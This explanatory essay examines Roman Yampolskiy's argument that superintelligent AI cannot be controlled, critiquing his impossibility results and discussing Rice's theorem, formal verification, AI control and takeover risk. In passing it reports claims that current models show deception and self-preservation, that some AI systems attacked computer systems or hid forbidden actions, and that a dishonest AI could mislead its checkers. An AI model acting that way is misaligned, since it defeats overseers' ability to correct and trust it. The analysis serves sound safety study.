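# Roman Yampolskiy, Modern Wisdom and the claim that superintelligence cannot be controlled

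## Yampolskiy, Modern Wisdom and the record of the interview

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people could never control an AI far more intelligent than they are. He thinks building one would almost certainly end in catastrophe. He made the case first in academic papers and then in a 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. Most people who know the argument probably heard it on podcasts, in long conversations with hosts such as Lex Fridman and Joe Rogan. He supposedly also appeared on *Modern Wisdom*, the British podcaster Chris Williamson's show, around the time the book came out.

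### What the claim covers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. A superintelligence would be much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Narrow AI does one task or works in one field, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Yampolskiy's claim is about superintelligence that is also general. He does not object to narrow systems, even those that far outperform people at their one job, and The Singju Post (2026), a site that publishes interview transcripts, describes him as urging developers to turn to them instead.

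People often use "control" and "alignment" as if they meant the same thing. Control is people's lasting ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system. Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people want. A guest on Clearer Thinking, the podcast of the mathematician Spencer Greenberg, gave an everyday illustration of how one can exist without the other. Parents are aligned with their children and try very hard to keep them safe, but nobody would say the children control them. Employees who disagree with their chief executive about politics and much else will still carry out the executive's orders.

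A proof that nobody can control a superintelligence would not be enough to show that it would cause a catastrophe, because the system might look after people as good parents look after a child. Yampolskiy also needs to show that nobody could reliably make the system benevolent, or that nobody could tell whether they had succeeded.

"Catastrophe" also covers more than extinction. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy opens by saying that he sees no good long-term outcome for humanity if people create general superintelligence, and he goes on to sort the bad outcomes into three kinds. Existential risk means that everyone dies, while suffering risk means that everyone is alive but wishes they were dead. In "I-risk", named after the Japanese word *ikigai*, a reason for living, people survive but life loses its point because machines do everything better. Someone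 could accept his view of control and still think the third outcome much more likely than the first.

### From AI safety to impossibility

Yampolskiy is a tenured associate professor in Louisville's engineering school and runs its Cyber Security Lab, which he set up. According to the biography in Closer To Truth's *Roman Yampolskiy on How Dangerous Is Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is publicity copy, he is widely credited with coining the term "AI safety" in 2011. By then Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who later appeared on *Modern Wisdom*, had been writing about the subject for a decade under the name "friendly AI".

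In his early work, Yampolskiy tried to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence. In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), he proposed a protocol for confining a superintelligent program so that people could benefit from it without releasing it. Even then, he hoped only that better confinement might delay the harm.

Yampolskiy now regards the whole project of controlling superintelligence as a mistake. In September 2026 Nate Hagens, who hosts the podcast *The Great Simplification*, asked him when he had started to realize that the problem might go beyond engineering. He answered that it took "almost a decade" (*TGS 233 Roman Yampolskiy Transcript*, 2026). He first went through the tools that people would need for control and argued, one at a time, that each was impossible to get. He had what he calls the "aha" only afterwards, when he concluded that control as a whole was impossible.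 He now finds it odd that he needed the technical arguments, since the conclusion seems to him like common sense and the old ambition like hubris.

He gave Hagens no dates. If the decade began around 2011, it ended around 2021, which roughly fits the other evidence. The topics in Clearer Thinking's *Superintelligence and Consciousness*, an interview from March 2021, include whether a superintelligence can be controlled at all. By 2024 he had put "uncontrollable" in the title of a book.

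This history matters for judging the claim because Yampolskiy has two different reasons for it. One is a set of impossibility results, which are proofs or arguments that no method could do a certain thing, given stated assumptions. A critic can examine these one at a time, and may find that a result holds but its assumptions do not fit real AI systems, or that engineers could do without the tool it rules out. The other reason is an intuition, which nobody can check line by line, that a lesser mind cannot stay in charge of a vastly greater one. His remark to Hagens suggests that he now relies heavily on this intuition and might keep his conclusion even if one of the technical arguments failed.

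Yampolskiy brings his technical arguments together in the book, which the academic publisher Chapman & Hall/CRC published in 2024. Its title roughly outlines the argument. He concludes that people cannot control an advanced system if they cannot explain how it reaches its decisions, cannot predict what it will do and cannot verify that it is safe.

### Modern Wisdom and its audience

Williamson ran nightclubs and appeared on reality television before he took up podcasting, which makes him an unlikely host for an argument about the limits of proof. Everything-PR's *Chris Williamson* (2026), a profile in the public relations trade press, describes how he turned a show from Newcastle, in north-east England, into a "top-5 global" success. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Modern Wisdom* gives a firmer measure of his reach, listing an episode he made in December 2023 to celebrate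 1.5 million subscribers on YouTube. Listeners sent in the questions for that episode, including whether anybody could grow a podcast without first going on the dating show *Love Island*.

Most of Williamson's episodes are about how to live. Podurama's listing for *Modern Wisdom* says, "Life is hard. This podcast will help," and names past guests including the psychologist Jordan Peterson, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman and the endurance athlete David Goggins. Sleep, social media and evolutionary psychology are frequent topics. Mo Gawdat, once the chief business officer of Google, discussed stress and anxiety in episode #788 in 2024. Williamson releases about three episodes a week, most of them between one and three hours long, so a guest has time to develop an argument for listeners who did not come for that subject.

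AI risk does come up on the show, however. PodcastMentions indexes the books mentioned in 1,068 episodes of *Modern Wisdom*. It lists *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, among the typical ones, along with *Atomic Habits* and *Harry Potter*.

### The missing episode

No recording, transcript or show page of a *Modern Wisdom* interview with Yampolskiy has turned up. His name is absent from the following episode lists:

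- My Podcast Data: #718 to #732, from December 2023 to mid-January 2024, and four episodes from August 2024 (#821, #822, #831 and #832).
- Apple Podcasts, in two listings from 2024: #770 to #775 in one copy of Williamson's *Modern Wisdom* page, and #783 to #788 in another.
- Play Podcasts' *Modern Wisdom*: #936 to #947, from May 2025.
- Podurama: #983 to #999, from August and September 2025.
- Podcast Insider, under Williamson's name: #1162 to #1166, from October 2026.

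These lists cover 65 of more than 1,160 episodes. The most likely year for an appearance is 2024, but the lists include only 23 of the 107 numbered episodes Williamson released between January and August of that year, so they could have missed one. Any quotation of what Yampolskiy told Williamson needs a recording to support it. Until one appears, his views have to come from the book, the papers and the interviews that do exist.

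### The AI episodes that do exist

Williamson's listeners have heard arguments close to Yampolskiy's from other guests. Bostrom appeared in June 2024 on episode #803, an 88-minute interview titled *Are We Headed For AI Utopia Or Disaster?* According to the show's description on Mofibo, Bostrom would explain what living in a "perfectly solved world" would mean and whether utopia or catastrophe was more likely. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his own podcast, appeared in 2025 on episode #979.

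Yudkowsky's episode, #1011, came out in October 2025 as "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All". In *foyle's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, foyle called it the best they had seen Yudkowsky communicate the dangers, and praised Williamson for keeping the conversation on track. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, so this is poor evidence of how ordinary *Modern Wisdom* listeners received the episode.

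Of the four guests, Yudkowsky is closest to Yampolskiy in his views, though they expect much the same outcome for different reasons. Yudkowsky thinks that alignment is possible in principle, but that companies will build superintelligence long before anybody works out how to align it. Yampolskiy thinks that more time would not help, because the solution researchers are looking for does not exist. A long enough delay could therefore solve the problem if Yudkowsky is right, whereas on Yampolskiy's view the delay would have to be permanent.

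Tristan Harris, the most recent of the four, is further from Yampolskiy's position. He used to be a design ethicist at Google and now runs a nonprofit, the Center for Humane Technology. His episode, #1079, "AI Expert Warns: 'This Is The Last Mistake We'll Ever Make'", dates from 2 April 2026. According to the summary in StationLM's *#1079*, people inside the AI laboratories called Harris's organisation in January 2023 to warn of an uncontrolled arms race, and he and Williamson discussed the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for checking what AI developers do. On this account, Harris worries about a failure of coordination between companies and countries, which doesn't depend on any view of what is possible in computer science.

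### Where Yampolskiy's case is on record

The lack of a *Modern Wisdom* episode matters little, because Yampolskiy has given many other interviews. In 2024, the year his book came out, he spoke at length to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and to Lex Fridman, whose podcast page for #431 lists him as the author of a new book. In 2025 he reached much larger general audiences as a guest of Joe Rogan, in a conversation available on Speak AI's *#2345* page, and of Steven Bartlett on *The Diary of a CEO*.

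In April 2026 he gave another interview, 47 minutes long, to *Closer To Truth*, a series on science and philosophy. The same month The Singju Post published the transcript of his appearance on *Triggernometry*, Konstantin Kisin's interview show. By the editor's account, he argued that humanity has already lost the battle for control, and that today's models already show deception and an instinct for self-preservation. His argument about today's models is separate from the book's impossibility results, which, if sound, hold whatever those models do. Evidence of deception could be strong even if every proof in the book were faulty.

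In June VladTV, an American outlet best known for covering hip hop, interviewed him for *AI Safety Expert Roman Yampolskiy*, under a headline that put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 99.9%. The Hagens interview, *Ep 233* of The Great Simplification, followed in September and ranged well beyond control. Its notes include nuclear deterrence, AI's water consumption, the finances of the chip industry and "intellectology", Yampolskiy's own name for a general study of possible minds.

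These sources vary in how reliably they record his exact words. A person typed the Fridman transcript, and it comes with a warning that it may contain errors. Headlines and editors' notes are less reliable still, because hosts and editors write them to attract an audience and tend to drop the conditions he attaches to a claim, such as the "if" in his opening words to Fridman.

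## Three limits: prediction, explanation and verification

Yampolskiy set out the technical side of his case in three papers written between 2016 and 2019, one each on prediction, explanation and verification. In each, he sets a very high standard, such as perfect accuracy or complete certainty, and argues that nobody can meet it. Much of the disagreement is over whether safety needs a standard that high.

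### Prediction

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict which actions a smarter system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof is short:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
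4. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

He repeated the proof word for word in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

The argument shows at most that nobody can predict every decision. Somebody might still predict nearly all of them, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance. The third step is also doubtful, because a person can predict a decision without being clever enough to make it. An engineer can find out a chess program's next move by running a second copy on another computer, without getting any better at chess. Yampolskiy cites the physicist Stephen Wolfram's view that running some complex programs is the only way to predict them. But running a copy of a dangerous system is itself risky, and the copy is a good guide only if it receives the same inputs as the original.

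Yampolskiy gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its engineers did not know which move it would make on each turn. They could predict only that it would try to win, and it did. A weak player facing a strong engine today also cannot predict its next move but is almost certain of the result. Contributors to Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, called this "Vingean uncertainty", after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. As a program gets smarter, people become less sure of its actions and more sure of the outcome. Bostrom had used a similar idea to argue, hopefully, that if people can influence what a superintelligence values, they may be able to predict roughly what kind of world it will produce.

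Yampolskiy quotes both arguments and agrees that people can often predict an outcome, but he replies that this is not enough. Any desirable state of the world can come about in countless ways, and he thinks the great majority of them are unsafe. The goal may also be vague, as in "make the world better". This problem is easy to miss in chess because nothing off the board is at stake. A player who cared about one particular knight could know who was going to win and still not know what would happen to it.

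But the weak player can also predict that the engine will never move a bishop straight up the board, because its programmers let it choose only among legal moves. This holds however strong the engine becomes, and the player can know it without foreseeing any particular move. Safety requires predictions of this kind, that certain things will not happen, and Yampolskiy's proof does not rule them out.

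They are much harder to get outside chess, though physics and chemistry supply a few. The Arbital contributors suggested that no agent, however smart, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. But they also pointed out that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated twentieth-century capabilities, and a superintelligence might likewise know facts that nobody has thought to guard against. Such surprises seem especially likely in human psychology, which is complicated and poorly understood.

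Yampolskiy's conclusion in this paper is milder than the headlines on his interviews. He writes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, but that people can still work towards "Safer AI" because they can make some predictions about the systems they design.

### Explanation

People might trust a decision they could not have predicted if they understood the reasons for it afterwards. Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that some decisions of an advanced AI will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and understandable. He exempts simple systems, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

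He gives the example of a mortgage lender that uses a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many numerical weights. The network uses a hundred facts about each applicant to approve or refuse a loan. A complete explanation would list every fact and every weight, which amounts to giving the applicant a copy of the network. The lender could instead name the two most important facts, but the other 98 also contributed, and a decision based on those two alone might have been different.

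To show that this problem is general, Yampolskiy compares explanation to compressing a file without losing information. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter version. The same holds at any length. A number can encode any decision together with the model and data behind it, so he infers that some decisions have no complete explanation shorter than the model itself.

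The arithmetic is right, but it covers every possible string, including random ones. A network that has learned from orderly data is not random, and the argument gives no reason to think the decisions people care about resist compression. Most explanations also don't need to reproduce the whole model. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would have changed the result, and the lender can answer that briefly and with complete accuracy by running the network again with the higher income.

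Yampolskiy gives another chess example that seems to work against him. A superintelligent chess program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. That explanation is accurate, and a good player could follow it. It proves that the move was good, but leaves out nearly everything that happened inside the program when it chose the move. Chess players rarely need to know how the program made its choice, but people dealing with a superintelligence might, since a plan could be an excellent way to reach the stated goal and also serve a purpose that nobody had noticed.

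Even a perfectly accurate explanation might be beyond human understanding. Yampolskiy compares this to telling a five-year-old where babies come from, which adults do by simplifying heavily or making something up. Engineers could in principle turn any neural network into an enormous tree of "if" statements, but people who could read each line would still not understand the whole. He also suggests that concepts requiring an IQ above 250 would be out of reach, because nobody has ever scored that high. IQ ranks people against one another and does not measure how difficult an idea is, so it is a poor unit for this purpose.

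Yampolskiy rejects the idea of building an AI that makes only decisions it can explain, because it would sometimes have to pass over the best decision, and doing so could itself be unsafe. His impossibility result does not settle whether explanations are worth that loss in decision quality. A hospital might accept slightly worse decisions in return for reasons its doctors could check, while a company racing its competitors might refuse.

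Researchers in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, have recently lowered their ambitions. One of the field's best-known teams is at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on understanding neural networks completely, by breaking them down into parts that people could interpret. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind in December 2025.

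Yampolskiy could reasonably cite both changes as evidence that a complete explanation is a long way off. They are weaker evidence that it is impossible, since a team can put off a goal because something else is more urgent. Lindsey does stress urgency. Many people monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. It also investigates the causes of bad behaviour, after incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

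A partial explanation may be enough for this kind of work. An investigator who wants to know whether a model was hiding something does not need an account of every weight. Yampolskiy's paper, however, says that "There is a huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it." He also warns that an advanced AI could tell believable lies tailored to what a particular person can follow. Monitors that look inside the model do not rely on what the model writes, which reduces this danger but does not remove it. In one of its methods, for example, Anthropic trains Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, and investigators then need a reason to trust the translation.

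### Verification

Verification means showing, ideally by proof, that a system has a stated property. It would provide the kind of prediction that safety needs without requiring anyone to understand every decision. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) argues that verification can never give certainty.

Yampolskiy defines a verifier as any agent that checks a proof step by step, whether a mathematician or a computer program. Verifiers make mistakes, so each one needs another to check it, without end. In practice the chain usually stops at a single human, whose brain nobody knows how to verify. Having a verifier check itself doesn't solve the problem, because a faulty one might wrongly approve itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also limits what a formal system can prove about itself. More checking makes an undetected error less likely but never rules one out.

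Yampolskiy applies the same reasoning to software, since checking a program is a special case of checking a proof. AI is harder to check than most software because it learns and because it acts in situations its designers did not foresee. He singles out self-improving software as a particular challenge. A proof about the current code covers later versions only if it also covers every change the program can make. He does not say here that verifying such software is hopeless, and he repeats his earlier proposal that each generation of a self-improving system should ideally produce a proof of its safety for outsiders to check.

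The endless chain of verifiers is a weak argument against AI in particular because it applies to everything, including arithmetic and aircraft software. It also applies to the paper itself, and Yampolskiy jokes in his acknowledgements that his argument is not guaranteed to be correct, "but probably is". People rely on probable knowledge all the time. Yampolskiy grants that verification can provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for", but reminds readers that it is never total. Even a tiny chance of error might be too much if one mistake could be fatal and the system had to run safely forever. This is the idea behind his later phrase "perpetual safety machine".

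### Why no program can detect every harmful program

A more exact limit comes from computability theory, the study of what computers can and cannot work out. Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to find one method that correctly predicts which will happen for any program and any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. If there were one, a programmer could write a program that used it to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite.

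In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others do not, no general method can correctly sort all programs into the two groups. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem in his papers on prediction and verification.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to harm. Their proof works as follows:

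1. Suppose somebody has written a program called Harm. Given any program and its input, Harm always correctly reports whether running that program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world. If T finishes, the new program then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T finishes, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
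4. Harm's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether T finishes. Since T could be any program, Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so nobody can write Harm.

Suppose T searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so Harm would have to settle the conjecture before it could report whether the new program was dangerous.

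The proof is sound, but it is about all programs, and a superintelligence would be one program. To apply the proof, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any other program, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that it has at least one harmful action available. Containing it would then require solving the harm problem for arbitrary programs. They do not conclude that containment is useless. They allow that people could settle for approximate answers, with an error rate that in the best case could be made as small as anyone liked, though never zero.

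*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the standard reply, appeared within weeks from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. It points out that engineers care about particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, despite Rice's result about programs in general. Likewise, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people still proved Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers can also write programs that are easier to verify, and they could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

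Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated some of this, arguing that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not be restricted in this way. CSER answers that real problems are not arbitrary, so a machine could solve them without running arbitrary code.

CSER is right about the mathematics, but its proposal could be expensive in practice because AI agents now routinely write and run large amounts of new code. CSER also accepts that a complex program may have unintended consequences, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

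The theorem also does not rule out a cautious checker. No checker can classify every program correctly, but one could approve only the programs it had proved safe and refuse the rest. If its proofs were sound, it would never approve a program that broke the safety rule, though it would refuse some harmless ones. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) establishes a limit of this kind, showing that no fixed verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy if the behaviour the policy permits is varied enough. Developers who relied on a cautious checker would give up some useful behaviour, which is a real drawback but very different from losing control.

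Proofs about particular programs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian technology site OpenNET, the proofs run to about 180 million lines and rule out crashes on any input of up to 64 megabytes. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed.

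These results are good evidence for CSER's point, though the property is narrow, since programmers can define a crash exactly but nobody can do the same for harm. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn in *The proof is in the spec*, a post for a verification company, that a proof covers only its own model of the program and its specification, the exact statement of what the program should do. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing the right specification.

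Yampolskiy had quoted researchers with a similar worry in 2016. They doubted that engineers could always identify which features of the surroundings to include in a model of an AI system, let alone model everything those surroundings might do. For a superintelligence operating in the world, this is a better argument than the halting problem, because it applies to a single system as much as to all of them and careful programming does not solve the problem.

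### A computer checks 15,000 pages

In the same paper Yampolskiy suggested that an AI verifier could one day re-check all published mathematical proofs. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math did this for the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, widely considered the longest proof people have ever written. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles.

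Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 departures from the published record were more serious. The largest involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for that theorem and used a different route.

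Yampolskiy's distrust of human checking looks justified. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 recounts in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) that the mathematician Daniel Gorenstein declared the classification of finite simple groups finished in 1983, but a major gap was filled only in 2004, with a 1,221-page proof. One flaw that AI agents uncovered had stood for nearly 40 years. If specialists could miss that in a proof they cared about, a panel of experts who declared a superintelligence safe would not deserve complete confidence.

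On the other hand, the theorem held up, and the chain of verifiers was manageable. The new proof is 43.1 million lines long, and nobody will read it all, but nobody has to trust the agents that wrote it, because Lean's kernel, a comparatively small program, checks each logical step. Mathematicians still have to trust the kernel and the computer it runs on, and check that the definitions and the final statement mean what they should. That leaves some doubt, but far less than when the proof depended on people reading 15,000 pages without missing anything.

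The kernel also counts against Yampolskiy's intuition that a lesser mind cannot keep a greater one in check. It could not have discovered any of this mathematics, yet it can reject a faulty step however intelligent its author. This works because group theorists agreed long ago on an exact definition of a finite simple group, but nobody has yet defined equally exactly what it would mean for a superintelligence to leave people unharmed.

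## From the three limits to the claim that control is impossible

Yampolskiy needs a further argument to get from his three limits to the conclusion that control is impossible, because people can control something they don't fully understand, at least when they are cleverer than it is. People rode horses for thousands of years without being able to explain or fully predict what a horse would do. In *On Controllability of AI*, he asks how people could stay safely in control of a superior intelligence and still benefit from it. He answers that they can't, because every kind of control gives up some safety or some control.

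Yampolskiy focuses on what he considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself to become more capable. He reasons that anyone who could control that system could also control an easier one. This is true, but easier cases may still have a solution even if the hardest has none, and he leaves those to future work.

### Telling a car to stop

Yampolskiy divides control into four kinds and illustrates them with a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!"

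- Explicit control: the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway, because it takes orders almost literally. Yampolskiy says Siri and many other assistants work this way.
- Implicit control: the car still follows the order but applies some common sense, so it pulls onto the shoulder at the first safe opportunity.
- Aligned control: the car works out what the passenger probably wants, guesses that it is a toilet, and drives to the next rest stop.
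- Delegated control: the car doesn't wait for an order. It decides that the passenger would benefit from a workout and stops at a gym.

Yampolskiy argues that explicit control is unsafe because people give ambiguous, mistaken and sometimes malicious orders. Under delegated control the machine makes the decisions, so people have already given up control. He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between these two that have some of both problems and can't guarantee avoiding either. "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both," he writes. An AI that obeys malicious users is dangerous, but if it refuses their orders, other people can't make it do whatever they like either.

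But the car that pulls onto the shoulder seems to do well. A passenger who asks to stop on a highway almost certainly wants to survive, so the car has both obeyed and protected her. Safety and control conflict only if she insists on stopping in the traffic lane. Yampolskiy can accept this, because he claims only that nobody can have both "with 100% certainty", and a single case where they conflict is enough to prove that.

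His four kinds of control also miss an important difference, because they describe how a machine interprets orders but not whether people can correct it afterwards. Suppose the passenger tells the car at the gym that she doesn't want a workout. She has kept a great deal of control if it drives on and none if it locks the doors, yet both cars count as delegated control.

### Handing over the decision

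In the best-known proposal for delegated control, Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Yampolskiy objects that these improved people would not be us. Their values might be unacceptable to anyone alive now, and an AI that served them would have to replace today's people or remake them. They might conclude that having children is wrong and let humanity die out. He cites a similar thought experiment by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in which a superintelligence decides, out of kindness, that future conscious beings would be better off not existing.

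Yampolskiy also argues, more generally, that a superintelligent adviser must have values different from ours, since an adviser with the same values would not be very useful. This is a mistake. A doctor who shares her patient's wish to get better is useful because she knows more medicine. An AI could likewise want what people want and know much more about how to get it.

Yampolskiy's better objection is that there may be no single set of human values for an AI to share. People disagree, contradict themselves and change their minds, and some of what they want is dangerous. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to align an AI with humanity as a whole, but less serious for the passenger, who only wants to get out of the car.

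Yampolskiy thinks merging people with machines would not help for long, because the human brain would become the slow part of the combined system, which would eventually stop using it.

### The order "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy's formal proof against explicit control consists of a single order to the AI, "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it must disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done as it was told. Either way, he says, the AI is not under control. He modelled the paradox on Gödel's incompleteness proof and on the liar paradox, "This sentence is false". He distinguishes the order from one that is merely impossible, such as drawing a four-sided triangle, because obeying this one violates it.

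The paradox shows that no agent can obey every order someone could state. But a sergeant who orders a private to "Disobey!" can still control him with other orders. Engineers could have an AI reject self-contradictory orders and obey the rest. Its users would lose nothing, because no AI could obey the rejected orders anyway.

The proof also doesn't depend on how intelligent the machine is. It applies equally to Siri and to a superintelligence, so it gives no reason to think control becomes harder as machines get smarter.

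The later paper *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) makes the weakness easier to see. It defines control as the ability to influence another system so as to bring about the states of the world one wants. The command "Disobey!" does not specify any state of the world, so under this definition an AI that does nothing in response has not escaped anyone's control.

### What the survey adds

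Yampolskiy and Mario Brcic, a computer scientist at the University of Zagreb, collected more than 40 impossibility results from mathematics, physics, economics and AI research, and recorded whether anyone had proved each one. Their verdicts on the results closest to Yampolskiy's case are more cautious than what he says in interviews.

| Result | Proved? | Their qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fully verify an AI | Yes | None |
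| Nobody can precisely predict a superhuman AI | Yes, but not rigorously | It depends on what "superhuman" means |
| Some decisions have no accurate, understandable explanation | No | The argument treats an explanation as a proof |
| Nobody can reliably switch an AI off | No | It holds only under limited assumptions |
| Nobody can control an AI | Yes, but not rigorously | Only "under degenerate conditions" |

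The degenerate conditions are self-contradictory orders such as "Disobey!" Brcic and Yampolskiy write that the proof covers only explicit control. They also point out that it applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even to a person's attempts at self-control. Most people control themselves well enough to hold down a job, so a standard that rules out even self-control is probably too strict to be useful. Brcic and Yampolskiy call for more research on implicit, aligned and delegated control. A year earlier, Yampolskiy had said he would show that all four kinds of control fail.

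The survey also weakens an argument that Yampolskiy took from control theory, the mathematics of how to steer machines. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that the best and simplest regulator of a system must contain a model of it. Yampolskiy reasoned that people cannot model a superintelligence, so they cannot control one. But as the survey notes, the theorem is about optimal regulators, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable although it measures little besides the room's temperature.

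In one of the survey's new results, a self-interested agent is accidentally copied, and the two copies want the same scarce resource. Neither can perfectly control the other, though they are equally intelligent. Perfect control can evidently fail without any gap in intelligence, which makes its failure between people and a superintelligence less remarkable.

The other result supports Yampolskiy's claim more strongly. Unless a person checking a decision has the full record of how the machine reached it, several explanations will fit what the machine did, and the checker cannot tell which is true. A dishonest machine can exploit this, and it gains more the better it understands the checker. Courts and politics already have this problem, according to the survey. A superintelligence would presumably understand its checkers very well, so a gap in intelligence matters here, unlike in the "Disobey!"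 paradox.

The two authors conclude that perfect safety cannot be proved but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable. They ask how strong a guarantee would be enough, but do not answer.

### Three claims in one

When Yampolskiy says that superintelligence is uncontrollable, he usually means all of the following:

- Nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence.
- Control of a superintelligence will fail in practice.
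- Losing control will be disastrous.

His arguments support the claim about guarantees fairly well. Brcic agrees with it, and so would most engineers, who don't expect certainty about anything they build.

To argue that control will fail in practice, Yampolskiy relies on the idea that mistakes may be irreversible. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but he argues that people will get only one chance with a self-improving superintelligence, and that where human survival is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". He also says that every security system eventually fails, and that anyone whose system has not failed should "just wait longer".

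Even when nobody can guarantee safety, the chance of eventual failure depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of an irreversible failure is 1% every year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, and the chance of getting through a thousand years is less than one in 20,000. Failure is then almost certain in the long run. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the yearly risks add up to no more than 2%, however long people wait, so failure is unlikely.

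Yampolskiy therefore needs a reason to think that the risk will not fall quickly. His reason is that a general AI can go wrong in endless ways and that every safety patch creates new weaknesses. He may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering that no theorem in the paper settles.

He also anticipated CSER's point about Rice's theorem. He agrees that engineers could in theory design a particular AI to be safe, but doubts that they will in practice. A top machine-learning conference might draw 10,000 people, and its safety workshop 100. He calculates that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as everyone else, there would be at most about a 9% chance that the first AGI would be designed for safety from the start.

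The calculation assumes that the inventor of AGI is chosen at random, with productive people more likely to be chosen. Only a few companies can afford to train the leading models, and the best known of them employ safety researchers. These companies' safety efforts may well be inadequate, but that depends on how they spend their money, which they or governments could change.

Yampolskiy's impossibility results give the least support to his claim that uncontrolled superintelligence would be disastrous. He writes that loss of control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", only that the superintelligence decides everything. Later in the same paper he says that an improperly controlled superintelligence would be disastrous for everyone. The link between the two statements is his belief that safe designs are a tiny minority of all possible minds, so nobody is likely to find one by luck.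 But developers train a system, test it and change what they dislike, rather than picking a mind at random. To predict disaster, he would have to show that this process will still produce a system with dangerous goals.

### Soares, Aguirre and Kaplan

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, tries to show this in *The Problem* (2024). MIRI argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's present understanding or methods.

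MIRI's Nate Soares made this case to a wide audience in a 2025 book with Yudkowsky. In a LessWrong post for its first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recalled that its admirers had ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon. (So8res is Soares's user name.)

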